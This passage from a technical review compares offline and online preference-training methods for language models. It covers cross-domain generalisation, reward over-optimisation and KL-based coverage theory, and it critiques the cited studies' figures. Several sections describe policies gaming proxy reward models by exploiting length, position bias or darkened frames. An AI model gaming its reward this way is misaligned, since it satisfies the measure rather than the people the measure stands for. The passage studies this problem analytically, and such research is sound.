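Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods do best in their own domain but generalise poorly. Their main evidence is Llama's generalisation gap, the drop in its score from Reddit to news, which is 31.8 points with DPO and only 3.8 with GRPO. But 27.3 points of that 28-point difference come from DPO's higher score on Reddit. On news, GRPO scored only 0.7 points higher, which could easily be due to chance even with 5,000 test articles.

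DPO gained 30 points over the initial SFT model on Reddit and 22 on news, while GRPO gained 3 and 23 over the same model. Preference training on Reddit posts therefore helped with news about equally under both methods. Judging the methods by the gap between their Reddit and news scores puts DPO at a disadvantage because it improved much more on Reddit. The image models that Tong and colleagues trained showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

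PPO shows the problem with the gap even more clearly. Its gap on Llama is minus 15.4, the best in the table, partly because its Reddit score fell 15 points below the SFT model's. PPO had the highest news score, but it beat DPO by less than two points. On these figures, someone choosing a model for both kinds of text would prefer DPO.

The gap in win rate also depends on the human summaries that the model has to beat, which differ between the two domains. The Reddit summaries come from informal posts, while the news summaries are the highlights published with CNN and Daily Mail articles. If one set is easier to beat, a model can have a large gap even if it summarises both domains equally well.

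These results don't prove that DPO and GRPO generalise equally well. Karouzos and colleagues trained DPO at ten times GRPO's learning rate, so GRPO may have moved less from its starting point. With more training, GRPO might have improved on Reddit too, and its news score could have risen or fallen. A fairer comparison would match the methods on Reddit score or KL divergence and then compare them on news.

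The results for the other offline methods better support the claim that offline training transfers poorly. On Llama, KTO scored about seven points below DPO and GRPO on news, and ORPO scored slightly below the SFT model. On OLMo, however, ORPO had the best news score by 11 points. With DPO, OLMo learned almost nothing from the preferences in either domain, so it stayed close to the SFT model and had a gap of only minus 1.

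### The starting model matters more

In some runs, Karouzos and colleagues also kept the same Reddit preferences but changed the data for the SFT stage, so that the models imitated news summaries, either alone or alongside Reddit ones. In other runs, both stages used synthetic data from the news domain. The next table gives the news score for DPO and GRPO in each case, with the generalisation gap in brackets.

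| Training data | Llama: DPO | Llama: GRPO | OLMo: DPO | OLMo: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 58.1 (31.8) | 58.8 (3.8) | 41.7 (−1.0) | 42.8 (8.3) |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 68.5 (19.2) | 60.7 (7.2) | 66.9 (20.9) | 55.9 (16.6) |
| SFT on news | 56.8 (11.0) | 63.1 (−3.0) | 60.4 (30.6) | 52.1 (15.9) |
| Synthetic news data | 78.5 (17.3) | 80.2 (7.0) | 72.3 (7.9) | 68.9 (4.6) |

GRPO had the smaller gap in seven of the eight comparisons but the higher news score in only four. On average, DPO scored 2.6 points higher on news. When SFT covered both domains, DPO beat GRPO on news by 8 points on Llama and 11 on OLMo, even though its gap was larger both times.

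In the last three rows, news is only partly a new domain because the models had already seen news examples. This situation is common in practice, as a developer may have plenty of articles with summaries but no human judgements about which summaries are better.

The SFT data changed the results far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO did. With the same Reddit preferences, Llama's news score after DPO was 38.3% without any SFT and 68.5% after SFT on both domains. Llama also won more comparisons on news when it imitated news summaries first and Reddit summaries second (56.4%) than in the reverse order (35.2%). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news damaged the summarising skill Llama had learned from Reddit. Adding SFT on Reddit after SFT on news and before DPO raised the news score from 56.8% to 65.6% and the Reddit score from 67.8% to 91.9%.

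One result on OLMo is hard to explain by generalisation. With the same preferences, DPO scored 40.7% on Reddit after SFT on Reddit alone, but 87.8% after SFT on Reddit and news. Before DPO, the two SFT models had nearly the same Reddit scores, at 43.1% and 41.5%. Adding news articles should not raise the Reddit score by 47 points, so something else about the training probably differed, such as how far DPO moved the model before it stopped. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show how stable these figures are.

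### Questions about cookery and requests about violence

The choice of method made little difference when the models moved from engineering to cookery questions, both from Reddit forums. Llama won 61.4% of its cookery comparisons before any fine-tuning. After training on engineering data, it won 62.0% with GRPO, 61.5% with DPO, and between 58% and 59% with the other three methods. For OLMo, SFT raised the cookery win rate from 57.3% to 64.4%, but adding any of the five preference methods lowered it to 58.6% or less.

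Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing domain has little effect on helpfulness, because clear and direct answers score well with the judge in both domains. But most methods produced little improvement that could transfer. GRPO raised Llama's engineering score by only 0.3 points over the untuned model, and DPO raised it by 6. A near-zero gap between domains in these runs is therefore weak evidence that preference training generalises.

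The judge may also have missed a real difference between the models. One cook asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The answer from the DPO model trained on engineering data was mostly about dripping fat, smoke and fire risk, while the answer from a model also trained to imitate cookery answers was about stock and gravy. The judge tended to rate both styles as helpful. Three people checked the judge's ratings by rating 60 pairs of answers in each domain. They agreed with the judge 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. This check covered only the forum questions, although the largest differences between methods were in summarisation.

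In the safety test, models were trained on cybercrime and tested on violence. The score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. On OLMo, KTO raised the score for violence from 48.2% to 61.6%, while GRPO lowered it slightly, to 46.6%, and ORPO lowered it to 41.9%. PPO had almost no effect on safety, even in runs with other training data. KTO, an offline method, therefore transferred better than the two online methods, GRPO and PPO.

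KTO did better still without the SFT stage, reaching 76.5% on OLMo. On Llama, skipping SFT raised its score for violence from 35.5% to 70.5%, possibly because the safety data mark only which of two replies is safer. If both are unsafe, SFT teaches the model to imitate an unsafe reply. However, a high score does not guarantee a useful answer, since the moderation tool would also pass harmless nonsense.

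### Synthetic preferences from the new domain

The highest scores came from training on the target domain itself, with preferences that no person had supplied. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, write three responses to each target prompt. They marked every non-empty response as preferred and the original human one as rejected. They call this pseudo-labelling. DPO, KTO and ORPO trained on the resulting data directly. For PPO and GRPO, a reward model trained on the pairs and then scored the policy's new responses to target prompts. (Online training can also use prompts for which nobody has judged any responses.)

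On Llama, this raised the news score to between 78% and 84% with every method except PPO, which reached 61.4%. Training on Reddit alone had produced scores from 35% to 60%, so the source of the data mattered more than the method. SFT, which imitated the larger model and used no preferences, scored highest, at 83.4%. On the safety test, KTO, ORPO and GRPO each raised OLMo's score for violence to about 96%.

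These gains partly follow from the way the researchers made the pairs. They labelled the larger model's summary as better than the human one in the training data, then tested whether a model's summary was better than the human one. When Karouzos and colleagues checked 200 synthetic pairs for each domain, the judge preferred the larger model's response to the human one 96.5% of the time for news and 97.5% for cookery. A policy that learned only to write like the larger model would therefore win most of its comparisons. People might prefer its summaries less often than the judge did, but no human raters compared the news summaries.

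The amount of synthetic data hardly mattered. The full set covered 287,000 news articles, but a tenth of it gave nearly the same results:

| Method on Llama | News score: all data | News score: a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| KTO | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| ORPO | 82.4 | 82.6 |

Karouzos and colleagues infer that synthetic data work mainly because they come from the right domain, but their Reddit scores suggest another explanation. After SFT on news summaries written by a larger model, Llama won 95.7% of comparisons on Reddit, more than it won after DPO on human preferences about Reddit. Training on news can't have made it an expert on Reddit posts, so much of the gain probably comes from the larger model's general way of writing summaries. To test this, researchers could have the larger model summarise Reddit posts, train Llama on those summaries, and test it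 on news. If the news score stayed near 83%, the domain of the synthetic data would matter very little.

Synthetic data also made the summaries much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much their meaning varied, on a scale where 0 means that they all say the same thing. On Llama, the results were:

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
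|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Synthetic news data | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With synthetic data, the online methods kept about three times as much variety as the offline ones. They had no such advantage with Reddit data, where PPO produced the least varied summaries of the five preference methods and KTO the most varied. The benefit of online training for variety thus appears only where the offline methods were copying a single larger model.

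Less variety can be harmless in news summaries, since sixteen summaries of one article should largely agree. But after DPO on synthetic data, Llama also summarised different articles, on food fads, a Greek island and the rules of football, with the same template, in which the article discusses one thing, the author argues another, and the article also recommends a third. About 10% of its summaries used such phrases, compared with 0.2% of the human summaries and 10.5% of the larger model's. Each summary reads well on its own, so a judge that sees them one at a time will miss the repetition. Karouzos and colleagues recommend synthetic data for constrained tasks such as news summaries, but for creative work they recommend SFT on both domains combined with online training.

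### Keeping to a format on unfamiliar requests

Outside its training data, a model can lose both quality and the ability to produce a usable answer. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained language models to adjust a loudspeaker. A listener types a request such as "make it warmer", and the model must reply in a fixed format with two numbers between −6 and 6, which set two sound filters.

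The rewards were based on about 90,000 times a listener accepted or rejected a setting. For each request, the researchers estimated how often listeners accepted each setting when offered it, then converted these estimates into rewards from −1 to 1. A malformed answer received −1. GRPO sampled new answers and looked up their rewards. DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs built from the same rewards, using answers from the starting model and some of the best settings.

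The researchers set aside all requests about voice clarity as an out-of-domain test. The next table shows the percentage of answers to those requests that were in the correct format. It covers Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, each trained at four KL penalty strengths.

| $\beta$ | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
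| 0.5 | 81 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 98 | 10 | 94 | 100 |

GRPO kept to the format almost regardless of the penalty, while DPO often broke it. Stylianou and colleagues attribute this to DPO's fixed data. The rejected answers included malformed ones from the starting model, but as the policy changes, it can make new kinds of formatting error that no preference pair covers. GRPO penalises such errors as soon as they appear in its samples. Stylianou and colleagues say the underlying weakness is that DPO's loss ignores responses outside its dataset, citing a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*

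The row for $\beta=0$ is poor evidence for this explanation. At that value DPO's loss is always $\log 2$, so the model learns nothing. If the researchers' code follows the formula they give, the 0% means that the starting model never produced the format. They report that the smaller untuned model produced it 54% of the time and the larger one 100%, but those models had a much more detailed prompt that listed suitable settings for particular words, while the trained models had only a short one. In some runs, DPO may therefore have failed to teach the format, whereas Stylianou and colleagues believe it destroyed the model's ability to produce it.

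This would also partly explain why a stronger penalty did not reliably help. It worked for the smaller model, but the larger one fell from 69% at $\beta=0.5$ to 10% at $\beta=1$. Staying close to the reference model doesn't help if that model can't produce the format under the short prompt.

Training on fixed data does not by itself explain DPO's failures. Stylianou and colleagues also trained the larger model to imitate the best settings for the training requests. This method is offline too, yet all its answers to the unfamiliar requests were in the correct format. The likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues measured in DPO fits these results better than a rule that offline training can't teach a format.

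The figures also do not show that new requests caused the failures. The comparison across values of $\beta$ covers only out-of-domain requests, and the same models may have made as many formatting errors on requests like those in training. If so, the problem would be that the responses were unfamiliar, rather than the prompts.

DPO had other weaknesses on this task besides formatting. Stylianou and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is the setting that listeners accepted most often. At $\beta=1$, the smaller model produced the right format 98% of the time after DPO, but its average score was 0.30, compared with 0.50 after GRPO. For the larger model, GRPO's best score was 0.53, only slightly above the 0.49 that the untrained model reached with the detailed prompt. Imitation scored 0.45.

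Running DPO after GRPO produced the best score, 0.60 for the larger model, with every answer in the correct format. DPO's pairs came from the GRPO-trained policy, and the researchers added the best settings where that policy had not found them. Four repeat runs averaged 0.58. But the gain depended heavily on how many answers GRPO had sampled per request. The researchers tried five values for each model, and adding DPO lowered the score in six of the ten cases, once from 0.50 to 0.27. They compared these values on the out-of-domain requests themselves, so 0.60 probably overstates how well the combination would do on another unfamiliar kind of request.

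## Does offline or online training over-optimise more?

Offline and online training both over-optimise. In the most careful comparison, which Tang and colleagues ran in 2024, quality rose and then fell under both, but online training reached a higher peak. It also generally produced better responses at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The comparison used only training prompts, so it did not measure which kind does better on new ones.

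### A gold judge in place of people

Detecting over-optimisation requires a measure of true quality at many points in training, and human judgements are too expensive to collect that often. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an OpenAI study, instead defined true quality as the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

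They optimised against the proxy using PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic (the best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55), so the study averaged over many prompts.

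The averages followed simple curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ sets the initial rise and $b$ sets how fast over-optimisation wears it away. Each method has its own $a$ and $b$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-$n$, it lies at $d=a/(2b)$ and has a height of $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, it lies at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and has a height of $b$ times that distance. The following example uses invented coefficients.

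| | Best-of-$n$ ($a=1$, $b=0.2$) | Reinforcement learning ($a=0.6$, $b=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 55 |
| Gain in gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 25 | 403 |

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak in the example comes at about 1,400 responses per prompt. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

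Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. In the formula for reinforcement learning, a small change in $b$ moves the peak a long way. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to about 400. A developer who estimates $b$ from an early part of the curve could therefore badly misjudge when to stop.

The study attributes the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each point gained on the proxy then brings half a point of gold score on average, so quality rises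 more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

A KL penalty kept the policy from drifting as far but did not solve this problem. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same as without the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. In the Flow-GRPO image experiments, by contrast, a KL penalty did preserve image quality.

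The study also warns against using KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimised. PPO had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons make a proxy harder to exploit. In the OpenAI study, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not raise the gold score, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

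*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured this relationship with newer models. The gold judge had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The 128 test prompts did not appear in the proxies' training data. The peak gain in gold score grew slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

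They also prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the bound. If $p$ is 1%, this happens when $K$ is about 2.6 with 600 comparisons and 8.7 with 300,000.

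Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt and increased $M$ by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. They tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the ideal policy, and left policy training for later work.

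### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues used a gold judge to compare offline and online training directly. They worked with T5, an older family of Google language models. The gold judge had 11 billion parameters, and the policy and the proxy each had 770 million. The gold judge relabelled the response pairs in four public datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots side by side.

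Both methods used the IPO loss, which sets a target for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly, while online training used them only to train the proxy, which judged new pairs from the current policy. The gold judge compared each policy's responses on 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong policy that had been trained online against the gold judge.

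In all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Online training peaked higher each time, by a wide margin on summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. Offline training had more chances to do well, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, KL strengths and training lengths for it but used a single setting for online training, which they had tuned mainly on summaries.

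Here too, comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence is questionable, because they may drift in different ways even though they use the same loss. The height of the peak doesn't depend on how one measures drift, so it is the more reliable result.

Online training can also exploit faults in the proxy that offline training never encounters. The proxy in this study took two responses together as input and had a slight bias towards one position, even though its training data presented the responses in random order. Online training easily exploited this bias, so the researchers scored each pair in both orders and used the difference between the two scores.

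### Why online training reached the higher peak

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap between offline and online training. One was that online training sees a wider range of responses. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than training on ordinary offline data, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to online training. Performance suffered only when the pairs were heavily shuffled. With the IPO loss, performance therefore depends on when the policy sees responses as well as which ones it sees.

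To test whether offline training did worse because its responses were too poor, Tang and colleagues built a new dataset in which the final online policy wrote both responses in each pair and the gold judge labelled them. Offline training on these much better responses improved the policy only slightly over its starting point. In theory, it should have produced a better policy than the one that wrote the data. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data.

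In further mixtures, pairing a response from the starting model with one from an early online policy worked better than pairing responses from an early and a late online policy. Larger differences in quality within a pair did not make up for distance from the starting model. The original data were also hard to beat, probably because the starting model had already been trained to imitate them. For a single round of offline training, these results favour pairs in which the model being trained generated at least one response, even if a stronger model could generate better ones.

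The third explanation was that the proxy ranks responses more accurately than an offline policy's implicit reward. It did, with 70–90% accuracy on its training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But a policy's ranking accuracy did not predict the quality of its responses. Online policies ranked the pairs in the dataset no better than chance, yet wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

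This makes sense because offline training reuses the same pairs, so the policy learns to tell them apart. In online training, the pairs change with the policy, so the policy has little time to learn any fixed set, but each update concerns responses it is likely to give. Both methods made the dataset's preferred responses less probable. The fall was larger offline, where training often lowered the probability of both responses in a pair. The proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, which helps to explain why online training eventually over-optimised too.

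The researchers next tested whether the problem came from losses that raise the probability of one response and lower that of another. They replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair. Online training still did better, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where there was little difference. Unlike with IPO, offline training on the shuffled online pairs did about as well as online training, so for imitation the range of responses mattered more than their order. RWR is also a form of imitation, so its offline version may do worse mainly because its samples lack some good responses, although this study did not test it.

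Online training also stayed ahead with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, which reached higher peak performance at a similar KL divergence. As the policies grew, the gap narrowed slowly with ordinary offline data but much faster with shuffled online data on two of the three tasks in this test, so the order of the data may matter less for larger models. Testing this would require repeating the experiment on current models, which are far larger and better trained.

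The study also didn't equalise the computation used by offline and online training. Online training has to train a proxy and keep generating responses, and a developer with a fixed amount of computation could have used that share for a larger policy or more data. The study doesn't measure any difference between the gold judge's ratings and what people want, either.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

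DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss falls to zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

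With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, models often performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Their win rate began to fall before they had seen any pair twice, so repeated training on the same pairs can't have caused the decline. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two losses, and with the largest model its win rate fell little or not at all.

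The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well. The fit is therefore weak evidence that DPO and PPO over-optimise for the same reason.

Length was one feature the policies exploited. Implicit reward correlated more closely with response length in smaller models than in larger ones, and models under a strong KL penalty also relied more on length. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the curves but did not remove the decline. Policies can exploit other features too. For example, DPO on an image score taught the video model to darken its frames.

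A developer would struggle to notice this from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' findings for IPO. Falling probabilities for the preferred responses are not a reliable warning either, because the win rate at first improved as they fell. Developers therefore need an independent judge to help them decide when to stop training.

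These runs show that offline methods over-optimise, often early, but none of them used online training, so they can't show whether online methods over-optimise less.

### A response that appears in no pair

In the jumper example, preference pairs that compare only blotting with the dry cleaner do not constrain the probability of boiling. DPO can therefore reach its lowest possible loss with a policy that recommends boiling 90% of the time, up from 50% under the reference model.

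A KL penalty calculated on fresh samples would detect the change. Nine in ten of the policy's new replies recommend boiling, and each is 1.8 times as probable as under the reference model. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.38. If the ratio between the other two replies stays fixed, the divergence is lowest, at 0.06, when the policy recommends boiling 53% of the time. The penalty therefore reduces boiling's share only to roughly its original level. Reducing it to the ideal 18% also requires a reward model that gives boiling a low score.

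The penalty is stronger against responses that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose the reference model recommends bleach in one reply per million, and DPO has accidentally raised this to one in ten. The pairs contain no such reply, so the DPO loss doesn't reflect the problem. A fresh batch of ten replies will contain one on average, and that reply will have a log-ratio of 11.5.

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this difference into a theorem about coverage. They define coverage by the largest value of

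$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

over all prompts and responses. DPO needs one limit, $C$, on this ratio for every possible policy. Some policy always gives the rarest response, so if that response has a reference probability of one in a million, $C$ is a million. Online training with a KL penalty needs a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, which can be much smaller. In both cases, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's own responses.

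DPO has no guarantee without the stronger kind of coverage. In the proof, the reference model produces only two of three possible responses. The DPO policy makes those two slightly less probable than it should, which hardly affects its error on them, and gives the remaining probability to the third. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so its value on the training objective is minus infinity.

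The guarantee for online training relies on a bound on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy for the learned reward must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy can gain at most $2R$ in reward over the reference model, so its KL divergence can't exceed $2R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20.

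This argument requires a limit on rewards, because online training would fail in the same way if the reward model could give bleach an unlimited score. Song and colleagues consider a limit realistic because developers usually clip or normalise rewards. They also point out that a modest KL divergence still allows very large changes in the probability of rare responses. In the bleach example, a 100,000-fold increase adds only about 1.15 to the divergence. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the reference model covers nearby policies reasonably well.

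The theorem is little help in predicting performance on new prompts. It compares responses to the same prompt and assumes, without proving, that the learned reward is accurate on average across prompts of a given kind, including unseen ones. It doesn't cover prompts from another domain. It therefore explains why online training might over-optimise less, but not why it might generalise better from Reddit posts to news.

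### Adding fresh samples to DPO

Song and colleagues propose a compromise based on the theory, called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It trains on the offline pairs with the ordinary DPO loss and also samples new responses from the current policy to calculate a KL penalty. The new responses need no labels or scores, so HyPO doesn't use a reward model. They tested it on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per method.

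| | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: HyPO | KL divergence: DPO | KL divergence: HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the summaries while keeping the policy closer to the reference model. It still did worse than PPO, which also uses a reward model to score its samples. Song and colleagues suggest that their theory may leave out some reasons online training works, such as better generalisation by the reward model.

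On general chat, DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0% to 28.4%, but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO raised the win rate further, to 30.7%, and left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged at 8.09. The researchers trained only the last four layers of the network, and training all the layers might give different results.

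### Remedies that stay offline

Huang and colleagues proposed chi-squared regularisation in 2024 to control unfamiliar responses without new samples. It penalises the probability ratio itself as well as its logarithm. In the bleach example, the ratio is 100,000 and its logarithm is 11.5, so the penalty is much larger. In the corresponding version of DPO, the implicit reward is $\beta$ times the sum of the ratio and its logarithm. With $\beta$ at 1, a response gains 10 points of implicit reward when its probability rises about ninefold, compared with 22,000-fold under ordinary DPO. The policy can therefore fit the same preferences while changing much less.

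Another remedy is to add an imitation loss on the preferred responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives this loss from a cautious way of learning rewards. Many reward functions fit a given set of comparisons, and the method favours those under which even the best policy would get a low reward. This prevents responses outside the data from getting a high reward merely because nobody has judged them. For DPO, the method is equivalent to adding the imitation loss.

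In an example from Liu and colleagues, DPO may give half the probability to a response that appears in no pair, whereas the imitation loss moves all the probability to the preferred response. This prevents the error but also pulls the policy towards one exact wording, which is how RWR can memorise its samples, so the weight of the imitation loss needs to be chosen carefully. In tests on two families of 7-billion-parameter chat models, Liu and colleagues report better results with the imitation loss than with DPO, on data like the training data and on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

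A later test was less favourable. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) combine the imitation loss with a length penalty and a correction for wrong labels, a method they call DPO-COV. They prove that its error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ comparisons, provided the data cover the best policy's responses well, which is a weaker requirement than covering every possible policy. They then compare the parts on a model from one of the same two families, trained on about 7,000 comparisons, using the length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4.

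| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.92 |
| DPO with the imitation loss | 5.50 |
| DPO | 6.29 |
| DPO with the label correction | 7.04 |
| DPO with the length penalty | 7.30 |
| DPO-COV, with all three | 7.61 |

The imitation loss alone made DPO worse, and the full combination beat the length penalty alone by only 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, so such small differences may be due to chance. A single score at the end of training also isn't enough to tell whether a method over-optimises, because quality may have peaked earlier. The safety test by Razin and colleagues is better evidence for the imitation loss, because adding the loss stopped DPO from reducing refusals, though that test measured a more specific failure.

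Chen and colleagues also describe an online version of DPO-COV that reverses the sign of the imitation term. In offline training, the term discourages unfamiliar responses because nobody will judge them. Reversing the sign encourages the policy to generate such responses online, because a judge will label them before the next update.

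## Why can fresh samples help without new human labels?

In most online training, a reward model scores the new responses, but its only information about human preferences comes from the old pairs. The coverage theory of Song and colleagues probably explains only part of online training's advantage. To explain the rest, Swamy and colleagues proved that online training should make no difference under certain assumptions, then looked for the one that fails in practice.

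### When both routes give the same policy

Online training and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as DPO's implicit reward and training finds the optimum in every case. The best-fitting reward model is then the implicit reward of the best DPO policy, up to a constant for each prompt. That policy is optimal for this reward because of the inversion behind DPO, so online training ends with it too.

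The proof also requires that the network can represent the best DPO policy, but it holds for any number of pairs and any coverage of the possible responses. This is compatible with the coverage theorem, because that theorem limits the size of rewards and so rules out some functions that DPO can represent. The assumption of equal classes is close to normal practice, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the output layer.

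If the two models differ in what they can represent, the result no longer holds. *Understanding The Performance Gap In Preference Learning* (2025) concludes that in such cases DPO, online DPO and training through a reward model can each beat the others, depending on which model cannot represent the truth.

### One round of fresh samples

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the conditions of the theorem. They trained Pythia models on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and was trained on the same pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post in the dataset from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The loss, learning rate and other settings were the same as in the offline version. They sampled all the summaries before training began, so this is a single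 round of iterative training as this report uses the term.

GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 600 new Reddit posts with human-written ones. The table gives Swamy and colleagues' figures for the percentage of comparisons each model won, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
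| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| One online round, from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| One online round, from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Offline DPO and the online round from the SFT model took the same number of training steps, but the online round scored about six points higher at both model sizes. Six points is only about two standard errors in a single comparison on 600 posts, but the repeated runs and the second model size make chance a less likely explanation. On the smaller model, an online round after DPO also beat a second pass through the old pairs by seven points, so the same preference data led to further improvement when a reward model applied them to new summaries.

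Besides coming from a different source, the best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more in quality than two summaries from the dataset.

In a variant of the experiment, Swamy and colleagues replaced the dataset with pairs that the SFT model had written and GPT-4o had labelled. An online round that sampled from the SFT model only matched offline DPO, since it amounted to relabelling the same kind of summary. A round that sampled from the DPO policy still brought an improvement. These results agree with the finding in *DeepSeekMath* that fresh samples matter more once the policy has moved away from its starting point. They also count against the idea that reward models do better only because they can learn from a wider mixture of data.

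### A judge may be easier to learn than a writer

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking an answer is simpler than producing one, a difference called the generation–verification gap. One simple rule can recognise that a reply recommends hot water for wool, but writing a good reply requires a suitable choice at every word. The reward model scores the finished reply, whereas the policy has to rate each possible next word by how well the reply could still turn out. DPO learns this more complicated function directly from the preference pairs.

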